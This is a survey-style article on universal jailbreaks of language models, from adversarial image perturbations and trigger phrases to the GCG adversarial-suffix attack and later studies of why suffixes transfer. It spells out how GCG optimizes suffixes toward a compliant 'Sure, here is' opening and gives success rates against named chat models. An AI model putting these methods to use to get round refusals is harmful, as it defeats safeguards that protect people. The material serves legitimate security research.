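# Universal jailbreaks of language models, from adversarial triggers to the GCG suffix and after

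## Single perturbations and trigger phrases that fool a model on many inputs, 2016 to early 2023

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a language model to comply with a wide range of requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers described the underlying idea for image classifiers in 2016, applied it to text in 2019, and used it to attack chat models in 2023.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, and builds an answer by choosing one token after another. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to lower a loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one. They find these adjustments with gradients, which give the rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. An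 attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, such as an image or a sentence, to find which small changes would most increase the error. An input altered in this way to make a model fail is called an adversarial example.

Chat models usually go through further training meant to make them helpful and to make them refuse harmful requests. This literature calls models with this training "aligned", in a narrow sense of the word. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. How an attacker can search for one depends on their access to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, from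 black-box attackers, who may only be able to send inputs and read outputs. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot has black-box access.

An attack is universal if it works on many inputs, as when one fixed change works on most images or one fixed string works on most requests. It is transferable if it works on many models, including models the attacker never used to build it. An attack can have either property without the other. A string might make one model comply with every request but fail on another model, and a prompt written for one request might work on ten models. An attack with both properties is the most worrying, because someone can build it on a model they own and give it to people with no technical skill, who then use it on a model none of them can inspect.

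### One perturbation for most images

By 2016 it was well known that a tiny, calculated change to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it. Each photograph needed its own calculation, though. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one change could serve for nearly all photographs. Write $x$ for an image, $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label the classifier gives it, and $v$ for the change, a pattern of pixel values that the attacker adds to every image. The pattern has to satisfy two conditions:

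$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The first condition limits the size of the change to $\xi$. The norm $\|v\|_p$ measures that size, either as ordinary length ($p=2$) or as the largest change to any single pixel value ($p=\infty$). The second condition sets a minimum fooling rate, requiring the label to change with probability at least $1-\delta$ on images drawn from the distribution $\mu$ of natural photographs. In the experiments that limited the largest pixel change, $\xi$ was 10, while the largest pixel value in an image averaged about 250, so people could barely see the pattern.

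The algorithm starts with $v$ at zero and goes through a set of sample images one at a time. If the current $v$ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest additional change that would move the image, with $v$ already added, across the decision boundary, the surface that separates one label's region from another's. It adds this change to $v$ and, if $v$ now exceeds the size limit, projects it back to the nearest pattern of allowed size. The algorithm makes several passes through the sample and stops once $v$ fools the model on the required share of images.

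Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one such perturbation for each of six networks from 10,000 training images, then added it to 50,000 images not used in the search. The table shows the results under the pixel limit, first on the network each perturbation was computed for and then on the other five.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Range on the five others |
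|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

A perturbation computed from only 500 sample images, fewer than the 1,000 categories in the dataset, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Perturbations also fooled networks they weren't computed for, though less consistently, and the highest rates were between similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Retraining on perturbed images helped only a little. It lowered the fooling rate on VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2% against a freshly computed perturbation, and after a second round of retraining the rate was 80.0%.

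Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for why one perturbation works on thousands of unrelated images, which is that the images share directions in which a small change crosses the model's decision boundary. At a Euclidean length of 2,000, the universal perturbation changed the labels of 85% of images, while random noise changed 10%. The best universal perturbation would do no better than noise if the boundary near one image had nothing to do with the boundary near another. For each image they then took the shortest vector that crosses the boundary, which meets the boundary at a right angle, and found that most of these vectors lie in a subspace with few dimensions compared with the number of pixels. A random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace built this way fooled the model on nearly 38% of new images. The algorithm finds an especially effective direction among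 those the images share.

The algorithm's deliberate choice of direction may not fully explain the gap between 38% and 85%. In a sequel, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved that if the boundary is locally flat and the crossing vectors lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, then a universal perturbation exists whose size grows as $\sqrt{m}$. Random noise would have to grow as $\sqrt{d}$ for images of $d$ pixel values. For real networks, $m$ was too large for this bound to explain why the observed perturbations were so small. Their second theorem takes curvature into account. Along some directions the boundary bends toward the image, so a shorter step crosses it, and deep networks have directions along which this happens for many images.

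### From pixels to tokens

None of this carries over directly to text. An attacker can take a small step along the gradient, making a pixel slightly brighter, and still have an image. Tokens come from a fixed list, so a small step from the vector that represents one token usually leads to a vector that represents no token. Text also has no counterpart to an invisible change, since a reader can see any replaced word.

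Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient anyway, as a guide for ranking replacements. They represented each character of a text as a one-hot vector: a list as long as the alphabet, with a 1 in the position of the character present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ then means subtracting 1 in one position and adding 1 in another. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, calculus gives a first-order estimate, a straight-line approximation, of what the swap does at position $i$:

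$$\Delta J \;\approx\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} .$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate how much each character swap would increase the loss, for every position and every replacement character. The attacker picks the swap with the largest estimated increase. Computing the exact increases would require running the classifier once for each possible swap. The estimates are less accurate because they rely on a linear approximation that holds only for small changes, and replacing one character with another is a large change.

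HotFlip, combined with a search over sequences of swaps, fooled a character-level classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. It succeeded on more than 90% of test stories, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. The changes had little effect on human annotators, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. For swaps of whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be a near-synonym and the same part of speech. With these restrictions, they could produce only 41 examples, 2% of the correctly classified reviews in their test set. The requirement makes sense for a classifier, since changing "good" to "bad" in a review ought to change the verdict. It matters much less for a jailbreak, because a harmful request remains harmful even with gibberish next to it.

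### Trigger phrases

HotFlip tailored each attack to one text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, joined its swap estimate to the universal objective and presented the result as a universal perturbation adapted to text. A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that the attacker attaches, unchanged, to any input from a dataset in order to cause a chosen error. The search looks for the trigger $t_{adv}$ with the lowest average loss:

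$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y},\,f(t_{adv};t))\big].$$

Here $t$ is an input from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$, $f$ is the model, $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives that answer. Averaging the loss over inputs makes the trigger universal. At each step, the search attaches the current trigger to a batch of examples, averages the gradient over the batch, and uses it to estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary token in each position. It then scores the most promising candidates by their actual loss on the batch, keeps the best, and repeats.

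The attack worked on quite different tasks. Putting a three-word trigger in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. Three models had each classified about 90% of the entailment pairs correctly, but a single well-chosen word before the second sentence reduced all three to below 2%. Accuracy on the contradiction pairs fell much less, with average losses of 8 to 19 percentage points.

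In a harder test on reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues placed a trigger before a passage to make the model return an exact phrase they had picked in advance, whatever the passage was about. This worked for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 32% of "why" questions. Their last target was GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. A trigger of six nonsense tokens made the small version produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. This experiment is the closest to a jailbreak because a fixed string steered open-ended writing toward a chosen kind of content, though GPT-2 had no alignment training, so the trigger had no refusals to overcome.

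Transfer between models was uneven here too. On entailment pairs, the one inference model not used in the search lost slightly more accuracy than the two that were. The GPT-2 trigger, found on a version with 117 million parameters (weights), produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from the 345-million version. The reading-comprehension triggers transferred less well, with success rates from 4% to 50% on three unseen models. Searching against two copies of the source model at once, trained from different random starting points, raised the success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and question type. Those nine exclude "why" questions, for which the search returned the same trigger as before. Deleting some tokens from a trigger weakened it on the source model but raised the success rate for "why" questions on one unseen model from 50% to 73%, so the original search had evidently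 overfitted to the source model. The 73% is weaker evidence of transfer, however, because the experimenters chose which tokens to delete by querying the unseen model.

Wallace and colleagues also explained why triggers work, in more concrete terms than the geometric account. The people who wrote the inference dataset had used certain words mostly in contradictions, and models had learned to treat those words as evidence of contradiction regardless of the first sentence. The best trigger words were largely the ones with the strongest statistical tie to a label. Reading-comprehension models had learned a different shortcut, matching the type of question to a phrase that looked like the right type of answer. When the experimenters cut each question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. This evidence suggests that a universal attack exploits something the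 model does on every input. Nobody found a comparable explanation for the GPT-2 trigger, which Wallace and colleagues called nonsensical.

A filter can look for nonsensical text, which is a drawback for attackers who use it in triggers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that a search could produce triggers that read naturally to people and still fooled classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) still starts from the premise that simple heuristics catch the ungrammatical triggers of 2019.

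### The same search, used to ask questions

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) took the next step in *AutoPrompt*, with no hostile aim. They wanted to find out what language models had learned before being trained for a particular task. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem, using a template that combined the input with a blank and a few trigger tokens, the same for every input. They then searched for the triggers that made the right answer most likely. For instance, given a film review followed by five odd words and a blank, the model would fill in a word that showed whether the review was positive.

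At each step, AutoPrompt uses the gradient to pick the $k$ most promising replacements for one trigger token, then runs the model on each and keeps the one that performs best. A second routine chooses which words count as each answer. The resulting prompts look like nonsense but outperformed sensible ones. The model RoBERTa classified sentiment with 91.4% accuracy using an AutoPrompt prompt and 85.2% using one the researchers wrote by hand. On a test of factual recall, AutoPrompt's prompts produced a correct first guess 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier single prompts.

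*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits AutoPrompt with fixing a weakness in HotFlip. HotFlip relies on a linear estimate of the loss, while AutoPrompt computes the true loss for a shortlist of candidates. The 2019 trigger search already did some of this checking, so AutoPrompt's advance was smaller than that account suggests. AutoPrompt also showed that a fixed string of meaningless tokens could steer a model toward correct behavior as readily as toward errors.

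### Too weak to tell

By early 2023 chat models were in wide use and people were jailbreaking them by hand, with role-play and invented excuses. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested automatic search in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* and found that it did no better than these manual jailbreaks, though it was natural to expect that it would.

The tests used two attacks, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), belongs to the HotFlip family. It improves a prompt one token at a time, using gradients to shortlist swaps and then scoring the shortlist exactly. GBDA, from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), optimizes a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text, because the distribution can change smoothly while text is discrete. Each attack could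 alter up to 30 tokens of a user's message and had to make the model emit a given toxic phrase of one to three tokens. A chat program inserts its own marker between the user's message and the reply, so the attacker does not control the last tokens before the answer. Earlier tests had mostly allowed that control, and the attacks were much harder without it.

When the adversarial tokens were placed after the question, the easier arrangement, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, while GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time. LLaMA had no explicit alignment training, and Vicuna is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. Even these figures may overstate the attacks' success, because any reply containing the toxic words counted, and Vicuna sometimes produced the phrase and then took it back.

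A low score like this could mean that alignment training made Vicuna robust, or that the attacks were too weak to find weaknesses that exist. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They used brute force to find short token sequences that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token, so each problem had at least one solution. ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Because the attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure against a model does not prove that it has no weaknesses. The test used only GPT-2, for reasons of cost, but GPT-2 was the easiest of the three models to attack, so the result probably holds for the other two as well.

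Experiments with images also gave positive evidence that the weaknesses existed. Some newer models accept images, which they convert into the same kind of internal numbers that tokens become. Images vary smoothly, so gradient methods from 2016 and earlier apply to them. Carlini and colleagues optimized images against four such systems, some built on Vicuna, and got the toxic output they wanted every time. Alignment training had therefore left internal inputs that lead to forbidden text. It was still unknown whether any sequence of real tokens could produce such inputs, because an image can result in internal values that match no token.

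Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would succeed. Their experiments targeted one prompt and one toxic phrase at a time, so they did not test whether a single string could work across many requests. The next month, Zou and colleagues answered both questions with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a modified AutoPrompt search.

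## The 2023 suffix attack: how GCG works and what it achieved

Zou and colleagues published GCG on July 27, 2023. Their program takes a request that an aligned model refuses, appends a string of tokens called an adversarial suffix, and keeps changing the suffix until the model complies. The request and the markers that a chat program inserts around it stay fixed, a restriction that had made earlier attacks much harder.

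### Aiming at the first words of the answer

Carlini and colleagues had set their attacks the task of producing a particular toxic phrase. Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening of a cooperative answer. If a user asks for a tutorial on some topic, the target is a reply that begins "Sure, here is a tutorial on" that topic. Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

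$$\mathcal{L}(x,s)\;=\;-\log P(y_1,\dots,y_H\mid x,s)\;=\;-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log P(y_i\mid x,s,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin with the target opening and grows as that opening becomes less likely. Computing it requires white-box access, because the attacker needs the model's exact probabilities and their gradients. It requires no harmful text, since the target only restates the request.

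The opening of a response matters because a language model generates each token based on all the text before it, including what it has just written. In ordinary text, a tutorial usually follows a sentence that promises one. Refusals tend to come in the first few words, so a response that starts by agreeing is already past the point where a refusal was most likely.

The target restates the request because a suffix could make a bare "Sure" very likely without helping the attacker, for instance by changing the subject and asking for a joke. Even after the longer opening, a model can still refuse, as Vicuna sometimes did in the earlier tests. Zou and colleagues therefore used the loss to steer the search but judged success by reading the replies.

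### One step of the search

Trying every possible change to the suffix is too slow. Llama, Meta's family of open models, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later plain-language account by Zou, Wang and colleagues. There are therefore roughly 320,000 ways to change one token of a ten-token suffix, and scoring each one exactly means running the model on it.

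GCG uses the gradient to narrow down the possible token swaps, as HotFlip and AutoPrompt did. For every position in the suffix, it estimates how much each vocabulary token would lower the loss and shortlists the most promising. It then draws a random sample of swaps from all the shortlists, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the true loss, keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from there. The method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient because each position is a coordinate, the gradient is used to shortlist changes to it, and the search greedily takes the best change it has tested.

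A toy example with invented numbers shows why the exact scoring matters. Suppose the suffix can contain only the words "apple", "river", "lamp" and "seven", and the attacker wants the model to answer a request for a cat's name with "Sure". With the starting suffix "apple apple", the probability of "Sure" is 5%, which is a loss of 3.00. The search shortlists two replacements for each position and samples three of the resulting four swaps.

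| Swap | Estimated change in loss | True probability of "Sure" | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word to "river" | −0.9 | 8% | 2.53 |
| First word to "lamp" | −0.4 | not sampled | – |
| First word to "seven" | +0.2 | not shortlisted | – |
| Second word to "lamp" | −1.2 | 4% | 3.22 |
| Second word to "seven" | −0.7 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Second word to "river" | −0.1 | not shortlisted | – |

The swap with the best estimate, putting "lamp" in the second position, actually raises the loss. A search that used only the gradient would have chosen it. GCG instead keeps "apple seven" and computes new gradients from there.

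AutoPrompt also checks its shortlist exactly, but Shin and colleagues designed it to pick one position first and compare replacements only there. If it had picked the first word in this example, it would have chosen "river" and never tested "seven" in second place. GCG compares swaps across all positions at once. This takes no extra compute if both methods score the same number of candidates per step, as they did in the 2023 comparison.

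### One suffix for many requests and several models

So far the suffix serves one request on one model. To make it universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over a set of requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with its own target opening. To make it transferable, they also added up the losses over several open models:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_m(x_j,s).$$

This is close to the objective that Wallace and colleagues used for triggers, with a sum over models added. They too had averaged gradients over two models in some of their attacks. The search is nearly the same, except that it sums the gradients to choose the shortlists and sums the losses to choose the winner. Before summing the gradients, it scales down large ones to a common maximum length to limit the influence of any one request.

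The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix succeeds on all those already included. This worked better than optimizing for all the requests at once. Adding models is simple if they divide text into the same tokens, because their gradients then have the same number of entries. This restriction applies only during the search, since the finished suffix is plain text that anyone can paste into a model with a different vocabulary.

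### AdvBench and the results on open models

No existing test suited this attack, so Zou and colleagues built AdvBench. Half of it consists of 500 harmful strings, from 3 to 44 tokens long, and an attack succeeds if the model outputs the exact string. The other half consists of 500 harmful behaviors, written as instructions on themes such as cybercrime, misinformation and threats. An attack succeeds on these if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which a human reader sometimes had to judge. An answer that would fail in practice still counted, so the success rate reflects how often the attack overcame the model's refusals much more than how much real harm the answers could do.

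A language model without safety training generated most of AdvBench. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviors by hand, then repeatedly showed the model five of these examples and asked for ten more. Behaviors generated this way probably resemble one another, so a suffix that works on some of them is more likely to work on the rest.

They attacked two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, the second of which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. In the first test, they searched for a separate attack for each of 100 strings and 100 behaviors. In the second, they searched for one suffix that would work across 25 behaviors, then tried it unchanged on 100 others. The table shows the success rates.

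| Model and method | Exact string, own attack | Behavior, own suffix | 25 training behaviors, one suffix | 100 held-out behaviors, same suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama 2, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

The last column shows the evidence for universality. GCG found a separate suffix for each model, using 25 training requests. On new requests to the same model, the Llama 2 suffix worked 84% of the time and the Vicuna suffix nearly always worked. These success rates were only slightly lower than on the training requests, which suggests that neither suffix was merely fitted to those 25.

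On Llama 2, the shared suffix worked 84% of the time, compared with 56% for suffixes tailored to single requests. This is surprising, because a tailored suffix has only one request to satisfy. Many requests may give the search a steadier signal than one does. Zou and colleagues informally observed that suffixes built on several prompts and models were more likely to have a recognizable structure, and parts of some read almost like instructions to open with agreement. But the 84% comes from a single suffix, and another run might have produced a better or worse one.

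The comparison with AutoPrompt helps explain why text attacks succeeded in July after failing in June. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt matched GCG on held-out requests even though its search method dated from 2020. The goal had changed from a fixed toxic phrase to an agreeable opening, which is much easier to reach. The new goal was not enough by itself, though. GBDA, one of the two attacks from the June tests, and PEZ, which also works through continuous values before returning to real tokens, never exceeded an 11% success rate on harmful behaviors. On Llama 2, whose refusals were harder to break, GCG's wider search more than doubled AutoPrompt's held-out success rate.

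Zou and colleagues argued that nobody had done this earlier because previous work had mostly attacked simpler targets such as text classifiers, where fooling the model with gibberish proved little. In their view, extracting a forbidden answer with any string that worked became worthwhile only with capable chat models.

### Results on closed models

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had already jailbroken Meta's open chatbot when one member, Zifan Wang, tried the attack on ChatGPT, a commercial system, and was surprised along with the rest of the team that it worked.

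For the systematic test, Zou and colleagues optimized three suffixes on the same 25 behaviors. They used both the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna for two of the suffixes, starting from different random seeds, and added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model, for the third. They then tested the suffixes on 388 other behaviors, using models they could access only through inputs and outputs: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 (in its "instant" version) and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google.

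| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
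| Success with any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row, which has the highest figures, counts a request as broken if any one of four strings worked. These were the three short suffixes and the long one made by joining them. Different strings could work on different requests, so the row does not measure the success of a single universal string. An attacker can also try all four, so it is a fair estimate of what someone with four strings could achieve in a few attempts. For a single fixed string, the best results were 79.6% on GPT-3.5, 34.5% on GPT-4, 38.4% on Claude 1, 1.8% on Claude 2 and 36.1% on PaLM-2, and no one string achieved all of these. The paper's text gives any-of-four rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, somewhat higher than those in its table.

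Zou and colleagues scored PaLM-2 more leniently than the other models. Its answers varied from one attempt to the next, and they counted a success if any of eight answers complied. In the bottom row, a request to PaLM-2 had up to 32 chances. GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests with no attack at all, so that baseline has to be subtracted from its figures to measure the attack's effect. The better Vicuna suffix raised GPT-4's compliance by about 26 percentage points.

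Joining the suffixes greatly raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification. During optimization on Vicuna and Guanaco, the loss on those models fell steeply and then leveled off, while success on closed models rose for the first half of the run and then declined. The suffixes in the table were those with the lowest loss on the open models, so stopping sooner might have improved transfer.

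Several open models not used in the search were much easier to attack, with success rates near 100%, although the rate for ChatGLM-6B was noticeably lower. These figures use the best of the three suffixes for each model. On Pythia-12B, simply instructing the model to begin with "Sure, here's" worked about as well as the suffix, so a high success rate there is weak evidence that the attack works.

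Claude 2 was the clear exception, as the attack worked on about 2% of requests even with four strings to choose from. Zou and colleagues noticed what seemed to be a separate filter in Claude's chat interface that stopped some requests before the model answered. They also warned that the attack's success on other models might partly reflect Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers. They did get Claude 2 to comply in at least one example by putting a hand-written exchange before the automatically generated suffix, but they reported no success rate for this method.

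### How the suffix differs from earlier universal attacks

The GCG suffix belongs to the same line of attacks as the image perturbations of 2016 and the triggers of 2019, but the three differ in ways that affect how to interpret their success rates.

| | Universal perturbation | Universal trigger | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker adds | A pattern of pixel values | A short token sequence before or after the input | A token sequence after the request |
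| Constraint | Size below a fixed limit, so people barely notice it | Length chosen beforehand | Length chosen beforehand; no need to make sense |
| Target | Any change of label | A chosen label or phrase, or text of a chosen kind | An opening that agrees to the request |
| Optimized over | 10,000 images | Examples from one task's dataset | 25 requests, on one to four models |
| Measure of success | Share of 50,000 new images whose label changes | Loss of accuracy, exact match, or a reading of samples | Share of new requests the model reasonably attempts, by human judgment where needed |

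Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could check success by comparing two labels, and their algorithm worked toward the same condition they reported. GCG searches for a suffix that produces a particular opening, but the experimenters judge the whole answer, so two groups could report different rates for the same suffix and model if one were stricter about what counts as an attempt to comply. The test sets also differ in breadth. A fooling rate on 50,000 photographs covers a wide range of images, while a rate on a few hundred AdvBench behaviors covers a narrower list that came largely from one model.

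### What automation added to hand-written jailbreaks

Universal jailbreaks in the broad sense existed before GCG. Users were already sharing hand-written prompts that unlocked many kinds of request. Zou and colleagues acknowledged this when they defended publication, and argued that such prompts took considerable effort to design and that companies could often patch them easily. A search program can keep producing new strings for as long as someone runs it, so blocking each one is a poor defense.

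Automation also lets researchers attack different models with the same method and budget, then measure and compare how well their refusals hold. The success of a hand-written prompt depends on the writer's skill, so a failure may only mean that the writer missed something.

It is less clear whether the 2023 suffixes were stronger than the best hand-written jailbreaks, because the only manual method in the tables is the instruction to begin with "Sure, here's", which is far simpler than the role-play prompts then in circulation. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work. The researchers did not report how many of the reworded requests would have worked without the suffix.

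### Disclosure and the companies' response

Metz (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that Zou and colleagues told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack earlier in the week of publication. They held back some of the suffixes but released the method and code because they reasoned that the techniques were simple, had appeared in similar forms before, and would be found by any determined team. They thought the release would add little harm at first, because manual jailbreaks were already widespread, but expected the harm to grow as models began to act on their own. Matt Fredrikson, one of the researchers, told Carnegie Mellon University that the main worry was that attackers could hijack autonomous systems while no person was supervising them.

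The companies acknowledged the problem but did not announce a solution. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Metz that the company was looking for ways to block such attacks and that "there is more work to be done." OpenAI's spokeswoman thanked the researchers for the disclosure and said the company was consistently working on robustness. Google's spokesman said the company's chatbot, Bard, already had important guardrails "like the ones posited by this research" and that Google would keep improving them.

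The findings also became part of a dispute over open models. Critics had recently faulted Meta for releasing its models for anyone to use, and GCG gave them a concrete example, since an attacker needs the weights of some model to run the search. Meta replied that open release speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. Both sides could cite the experiment, because the researchers had used open weights to find a weakness in systems whose weights were private.

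All three companies could block the strings they had received. Zou and colleagues expected some of those strings to stop working, but they knew of no way to prevent the whole class of attack. Researchers had tried for about ten years to protect image classifiers against similar attacks without finding a reliable defense.

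## Tests of whether the suffixes are universal and why they transfer, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 transfer results came from only a few suffixes, so it was unclear how often another run of the search would produce one that transferred as well. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran the search many more times and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They use "universal" in the title to mean transferable.

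### Failed transfer between open models

Meade and colleagues began with three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models from the 2023 work. They ran GCG three times on each and reported the average of the three runs, whereas the 2023 figures for open models used the best of three suffixes. They also made the test stricter. Because 25 of AdvBench's original instructions contain the word "bomb", they used a more varied subset of 50 requests and optimized on 25 of them. Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful text, judged the answers, replacing a rule that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Finally, they subtracted the attack success rate (ASR) that each model showed with no suffix at all:

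$$\Delta\text{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\big).$$

Some suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B, two models not used in the search. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling-7B.

The three models with no increase had all gone through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between answers so that it favors the better ones. Most of the others had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, including refusals. OpenChat-3.5 was an exception, because it resisted the suffixes without preference optimization for safety. Searching for suffixes directly on the preference-optimized models helped little. Suffixes made for Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Suffixes made for Llama 2 7B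 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa.

These models differ in more than their training method, so the best evidence comes from two models with the same starting point. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, on answers from Llama 2 Chat. Across five sets of unsafe requests, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for Llama 2 Chat. But it was less robust to GCG, which found effective suffixes for it within the first few steps of the search, while Llama 2 Chat was slow and difficult to break.

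A failed search can also mean that the search was weak, as Carlini and colleagues had shown a year earlier. Meade and colleagues stopped each run after 24 hours and claimed only that GCG does not reliably find a transferable suffix for these models, not that none exists. They closely reproduced the 2023 results on Vicuna and again found transfer to GPT-3.5, but little to GPT-4. Their Llama 2 results varied greatly between runs, so the 84% that a single suffix achieved on that model in 2023 was probably a lucky result. In the journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they dropped "universal" from the title and called the suffixes "not consistently transferable".

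### The Vicuna conjecture

Zou and colleagues had already suggested why GPT-3.5 might be a special case. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it a rough copy of the model behind ChatGPT, and researchers working on images had long known that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. If so, the success rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 might be lower partly because those models are less similar to Vicuna, which would make the lower rates weaker evidence of progress in safety. Zou and colleagues proposed testing this by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on the originals improve. In a suggestive result of their own, suffixes found on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had a higher average success rate on closed models than suffixes from other sources, but an average over several targets doesn't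 show that Claude itself became easier to attack.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, essentially ran the proposed test, using open models as both source and target. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained the source model on the target's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the target, whether they came from a fixed collection or were newly optimized suffixes. The result supports the conjecture's mechanism, since the trained model had seen none of the target's answers to harmful requests. It cannot show how much of the 2023 success on GPT-3.5 came from Vicuna's training.

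Angell and colleagues also compared 20 open models with one another, without any retraining. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its representation of each, the vector of internal numbers the model computes at a late layer. For every prompt they listed the 100 prompts with the nearest vectors. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of such neighbor links in two models, their similarity is

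$$m=\frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|},$$

the share of links that both models have in common. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. For similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Dissimilar pairs gave mixed results, and some of them showed strong transfer anyway. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The collection covered 33 kinds of jailbreak, including role-play and encoded text, so the finding concerns transfer in general and isn't specific to suffixes.

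### One suffix on many requests

Suffixes have worked more reliably across requests than across models. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes made for fine-tuned models worked on new requests from other subject areas, such as hate speech, although they were noticeably weaker on one of the five test sets.

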